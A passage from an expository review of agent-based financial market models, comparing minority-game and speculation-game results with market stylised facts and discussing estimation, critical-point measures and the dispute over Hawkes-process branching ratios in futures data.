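| Correlation between returns | Cristelli and colleagues: none after the first few minutes | detectable for 13 rounds | speculation game, one fixed setting |
| Tail exponent | Chakraborti and colleagues: 2.8 to 3 for US shares; Cristelli and colleagues: 2 to 4 overall | 3.8 | optional trading, settings adjusted to match |
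| Tail exponent | as above | 2.8 | simplified optional trading, one of several settings |
| Tail exponent | as above | 3.8 | speculation game, same fixed setting |
| Volatility correlation, power-law exponent | Cristelli and colleagues: typically 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.21 | optional trading; 0.09 to 0.6 at other settings |
| Volatility correlation, power-law exponent | as above | 0.64 | changing wealth, close to the critical point |
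| Volatility correlation, exponential rate | Katahira and colleagues: 0.005 per day for gold, 0.007 for IBM | 0.006 per round | speculation game, same fixed setting |
| Change to normal returns | Cristelli and colleagues: visible in yearly returns, but uncertain | gradual, but unreliable up to 20 rounds | speculation game, same fixed setting |
| Change to normal returns | as above | clear within 64 rounds at α = 0.64, absent at α = 0.32 | changing wealth and optional trading |
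| Volume | Katahira and colleagues: rises with volatility | correlation of 0.84 with volatility | speculation game, same fixed setting |
| Volume | as above | clusters along with volatility | optional trading |

In the game with optional trading, the tail exponent is 3.8. Challet and colleagues compare this with a market value of 4, but the two exponents appear to describe different curves, so the match is less exact than it seems. If the share of moves larger than x falls as x⁻³, the share of moves of about size x falls as x⁻⁴. This would also explain why Galla and colleagues give a range of 3 to 5 for real markets, while Cristelli and colleagues give 2 to 4. Moves of twice the size are about 14 times rarer with an exponent of 3.8, and eight times rarer with an exponent of 3.

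The game's two best values also come from different simulated markets. Challet and colleagues obtained the tail exponent with 1,001 speculators and 1,200 producers, and the volatility exponent of 0.21 with 501 speculators and 1,000 producers. In the simplified version, the setting with a tail exponent of 2.8 produced volatility clustering. But with ten times as many speculators per pattern, the tail exponent was 1.4 and volatility no longer clustered.

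In *Stylized facts in minority games with memory*, Challet and colleagues argue that a reasonable market model should not need fine-tuning, because all kinds of financial markets have power-law tails. Their game does not yet meet this standard, because its tail exponent varies with the settings.

The speculation game does better because all its values come from one setting, but those values match market data only under different assumptions about how long a round lasts. The decay of volatility matches gold and IBM only if a round lasts about a day. Returns would then stay correlated for more than two trading weeks, whereas in real markets the correlation disappears within minutes. The conflict may be minor, because even a correlation of 0.01 is statistically detectable in a simulation of 50,000 rounds.

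Reproducing 10 of 11 stylised facts also amounts to fewer than 10 independent successes, because some of the facts tend to occur together. A series that alternates between calm and turbulent periods will tend to show volatility clustering, intermittency, heavy tails and a slow decay of volatility correlation, all of which are on the list.

Large falls in share prices are more common than equally large rises, but the game studied by Katahira and colleagues lacks this asymmetry. They suggest this is because its players treat rises and falls alike. Challet and colleagues observed a repeating cycle of crashes in a minority game with 32 patterns, 300 speculators per pattern and 10 producers per pattern. After a crash, almost all speculators stayed out, so the producers' orders made the price predictable again. Speculators gradually returned, their number fluctuated more and more, and eventually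 many rushed in at once and caused another price jump. These jumps were as likely to go up as down because the minority game also treats rises and falls alike.

### Different models, same facts

A price series shows the result of many orders but not the reasons for them. If a share price suddenly jumps, a hundred traders may have copied one another, or a hundred independent speculators may have bought because their scores turned positive in the same round. A single fund may have placed a large order, or an ordinary order may have arrived when hardly anyone was offering shares. A model that produces such jumps with the right frequency offers a possible explanation but doesn't rule out the others, which economists call an identification problem.

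Several families of models reproduce fat tails, and many also reproduce volatility clustering:

- In herding models, traders form groups whose members place the same order. Large groups cause large price moves.
- In models with fundamentalists and chartists, such as the one by Lux and Marchesi, traders switch between betting on fundamental value and following trends.
- In order-book models, buy and sell offers arrive according to statistical rules and wait for a matching order. Katahira and colleagues class these as "zero-intelligence" models because their traders do not learn.

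Models derived from the minority game differ in how they explain volatility clustering. In the grand canonical game, volatility clusters because many speculators enter and leave together. In the speculation game, the number of players who place orders stays roughly constant, between a third and a half of the total, and volume changes because wealthier players place larger orders. Katahira and colleagues found no synchronized entry in their simulations.

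Cristelli and colleagues consider the short list of stylised facts the main obstacle to progress, because it gives researchers too little information to compare models. A power law is not enough to choose between models either. Yeung and Zhang call the idea that markets are in a critical state a conjecture and note that power laws can have other origins. *Instability and Information* gives the example of random shocks that multiply a quantity instead of adding to it.

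### Estimating a model from data

Researchers can estimate agent-based models with a fixed procedure instead of comparing curves by eye. In the method of simulated moments, they choose some statistics, such as the tail exponent and the correlation of volatility after 1, 10 and 100 days. They then simulate the model and adjust its settings until its statistics are as close as possible to those of the market data. A model with five adjustable settings can often match five statistics, so a real test needs more statistics than settings. If the remaining distance is larger than chance would explain, researchers reject the model. Likelihood methods instead calculate how probable the whole observed series is under each model.

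Such methods can rank rival models and show which settings the data leave undetermined, but they cannot distinguish between models that imply the same prices. The ranking may also change with the choice of statistics. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) cites an application to an extended version of Chiarella's model, in which some traders follow trends and others trade on fundamental value.

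Researchers obtained the minority-game results in the table by varying the settings and comparing the simulated series with published market values, so these results are not estimates in this sense. In 2000, Challet and colleagues called for further work to calibrate the game to particular markets. Wiesinger and colleagues came closer to estimation when they fitted games with different payoffs to Nasdaq returns, but they judged these games by their forecasts. Outside trending periods, minority and majority payoffs did equally well.

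The minority game is also hard to fit to market data. Its settings include the numbers of speculators, producers and patterns, the benchmark ε, and the length of a round in clock time. Each simulation needs a random draw of strategy tables, and near the critical point two runs with the same settings can have different kinds of returns. Researchers would therefore have to average over many runs, but a real market has only one history.

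### Exchange rates after recent moves

A more direct test looks for the predictability that the game describes. Marsili and Piai, in *Colored minority games*, extended the theory to patterns that occur with different frequencies. Common patterns have more influence on the scores, so speculators remove most of the imbalance after these patterns and leave more of it after rare ones. If τ is a pattern's frequency relative to the average, the typical imbalance after it is proportional to

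1/(1 + χτ)

The number χ grows without limit as the market approaches the critical point. When χ = 10, the imbalance after a pattern that occurs one-tenth as often as average is about ten times as large as after a pattern that occurs twice as often as average. For patterns that are common enough, the imbalance is inversely proportional to frequency.

Marsili and Piai looked for this relation in the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark in 1993. They sampled the rate about every five minutes and marked each interval according to whether the rate had risen by more than 0.03%. The last four marks could form any of 16 patterns. For each pattern, they divided the average next change in the rate by its standard deviation.

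The researchers found only "very weak" evidence for the predicted relation, and could not rule out that the average change after every pattern was zero. They note that this would be expected in a very efficient market. The result would also be expected if the minority game had nothing to do with exchange rates.

Chance alone can make rare patterns look more predictable. If all true averages are zero, the typical measured average is about one standard error. That is 0.01 standard deviations for a pattern that occurs 10,000 times and 0.05 for one that occurs 400 times, so the rarer pattern appears five times as predictable. The theory predicts a steeper relation, up to a factor of 25 in this example, so a convincing test would have to measure the slope accurately.

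Such a test needs much more data. Detecting an average change of 0.01 standard deviations at two standard errors requires 40,000 occurrences of a pattern, or 640,000 observations for 16 equally common patterns. Marsili and Piai put their sample at about 100,000 observations. (In a note, they give a figure of 100 observations per trading day, which would put the sample closer to 26,000.) Using fewer patterns would reduce the noise but could combine situations that traders treat differently, and nobody knows which patterns currency traders use.

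### Measuring the distance from the critical point

If χ were measurable, it would also indicate how close a market is to the critical point. Challet and colleagues proposed instead using the time that returns take to become normally distributed, because it grows as their simulated market approaches the critical point. Galla and colleagues suggested kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of the return distribution are, which also increases near the critical point.

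Converting either quantity into a distance from the critical point requires a calibration curve, which depends on the version of the game. In games with changing wealth, the critical value of α was about 0.6 when speculators had to trade and about 0.32 in the version that let them stay out and replaced bankrupt ones. In the grand canonical game, kurtosis also falls as the market grows, so high kurtosis could mean that a market is close to the critical point or that it has few independent traders.

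The change to normal returns is also hard to observe because it takes so long that few independent observations are available. Cristelli and colleagues use the example of a share with prices from 1966 to 1998, which gives about 32 separate yearly returns. They warn that the apparent change could result from too little data, or from changes in the markets over the period.

Challet and Marsili instead use trading volume to suggest that real markets are near a critical point. Volatility clusters in real markets because trading volume fluctuates strongly. In their game, such fluctuations require speculators to act together, which happens only near the critical point. But other models, including the speculation game, can produce changes in volume without speculators entering and leaving together.

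### Who trades against the last move?

Records that identify each trader's orders could show what prices cannot, such as which traders buy and which sell after a price rise. But selling after a rise does not prove that a trader expects the price to fall.

Cristelli and colleagues describe a 1989 model by Kim and Markowitz in which two groups trade in opposite directions without disagreeing about the future. Rebalancers keep half of their wealth in shares. Portfolio insurers protect a minimum level of wealth by holding shares worth a fixed multiple of their wealth above that minimum. Suppose a rebalancer and an insurer each start with €50 in cash and five shares priced at €10, and the insurer uses a multiple of 2 and a minimum of €75. If the share price rises to €12, each has €110. The rebalancer now wants €55 in shares and sells €5 worth. The insurer wants 2 × (110 − 75) = €70 in shares and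 buys €10 worth. In trading records, the rebalancer would look like a contrarian and the insurer like a trend follower.

Market makers can also look like contrarians, because they sell when others buy, whatever they expect to happen next.

A sharper test of the minority rule would examine when traders change their methods. Under the minority payoff, traders would abandon a method that puts them on the crowded side even if the price later moves in their favor, while in the $-game they would keep it. To tell which payoff fits better, researchers would need long-term records of individual traders and a way to infer their methods from their orders.

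In Marsili and Piai's model, some traders act less often than others. These infrequent traders were more likely to stick to one strategy, because their own market impact gave them less reason to switch. The traders who kept switching, most of whom traded frequently, caused the unpredictable part of the volatility. A study of real trading accounts could test whether people who trade more often also change their methods more often.

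### How much activity do markets generate themselves?

Large price moves often have no obvious cause in the news. Cristelli and colleagues reproduce a list of the ten largest daily moves in the S&P index between the Second World War and 1989, with the explanations the *New York Times* gave. The newspaper reported "no basic reason" for a fall of 6.7% on September 3, 1946. It attributed the fall of 20.5% on October 19, 1987 to worry over the dollar and the trade deficit, but these worries hardly seem large enough to account for it.

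Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated how many price changes result from earlier price changes. They used a Hawkes process, a statistical model that researchers also apply to earthquakes and their aftershocks. At any time t, the expected number of price changes per second is

λ(t) = μ + Σ h(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the rate of price changes with outside causes, such as news. The sum runs over all earlier price changes, at times tᵢ. The function h describes how much each earlier change raises the current rate, and this effect fades with time.

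The total area under h is the branching ratio, n, the average number of further price changes that one price change directly triggers. These trigger others in turn, so an outside event leads to 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n) price changes, including the first. If n is below 1 and μ is constant, n is also the share of price changes that are reactions to earlier ones. With n = 0.7, 100 outside events lead to about 333 price changes, of which 233 are reactions. At n = 1, the critical value, the average number of reactions becomes infinite.

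Filimonov and Sornette applied this model to 24 million price changes in E-mini S&P 500 futures from 1998 to 2010. They used the midpoint between bid and ask, which avoids bid-ask bounce, and fitted the model separately to windows of 10 to 30 minutes. The self-generated share of price changes rose from about 30% in 1998 to more than 70% after 2007.

### The dispute over bias

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, instead found n close to 1 for the same futures throughout 1998 to 2011, with no upward trend. Filimonov and Sornette had assumed that the effect of a price change fades exponentially. Hardiman and colleagues used a power-law decay, which is much slower, and fitted it to two-month periods.

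A short window misses slow reactions. Suppose the total amount of feedback, n, is 1 and the share of reactions that take longer than T seconds is (τ₀/T)^0.15, where τ₀ is the shortest reaction time. With τ₀ = 1 second, a 30-minute window contains about 67% of the reactions. If traders speed up and τ₀ falls to 0.01 seconds, it contains about 84%. The estimate of n would rise even though n had not changed.

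To test this explanation, Hardiman and colleagues generated artificial data with n = 1 and reaction times that became shorter over the years. When they fitted the exponential model to 30-minute windows, the estimates of n were below 1 and rose steadily, much as Filimonov and Sornette had found. The two teams therefore agree that fast feedback increased, but they disagree about the total amount of feedback.

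The higher estimate can also be biased. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, introduced a simple way to estimate n without choosing a formula for h. It compares the mean and the variance of the number of price changes in long windows:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance)

If price changes occur independently at a constant rate, the number of changes per window has equal mean and variance, and n is zero. Feedback makes the changes cluster, which raises the variance, but changes in the flow of news have the same effect. Suppose that half the windows are quiet, with 50 price changes on average, and half are busy, with 150, and that no price change triggers another. The mean is 100 and the variance is 100 + 50² = 2,600, so the formula gives n ≈ 0.80 when the true value is zero.

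Filimonov and Sornette similarly warned in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) that a market can appear critical because of how researchers fit the model. Hardiman and colleagues had corrected for the usual rise in activity at the start and end of each trading day, but not for differences between quiet and busy days.

*Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) agrees with Hardiman and colleagues about the bias in the original estimate. But the question remained open. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* lists a later article that, judging by its title, rejects criticality. It also lists work on quadratic Hawkes processes, which drop the assumption that the effects of past events add up. Hardiman and Bouchaud had already considered it very plausible that real markets violate this assumption. Estimates of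 n therefore support a substantial contribution of feedback to short-term price changes, but the estimated share depends on the method.

### Feedback of any kind

Even an exact value of n would not show that markets follow a minority rule. Filimonov and Sornette's model uses only the times of price changes, not their direction, so it treats a rise that triggers another rise, as among trend followers, the same as a rise that triggers a fall, as among contrarians. Some of the apparent feedback may not involve reactions to prices. A fund that splits a large order into many small ones causes a cluster of price changes, although it decided on all the orders in advance.

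The basic minority game does not model the timing of price changes, because every trader places an order in every round. Versions with optional trading have busy and quiet periods, so one could calculate a branching ratio for them. A match with real markets would not show that those markets work like a minority game, since herding and trend following also make activity cluster.

A Hawkes process of this kind also leaves out the game's most characteristic feedback, in which speculators' reactions can make the market calmer when producers are present. The function h is never negative, so a price change can only make further price changes more likely.
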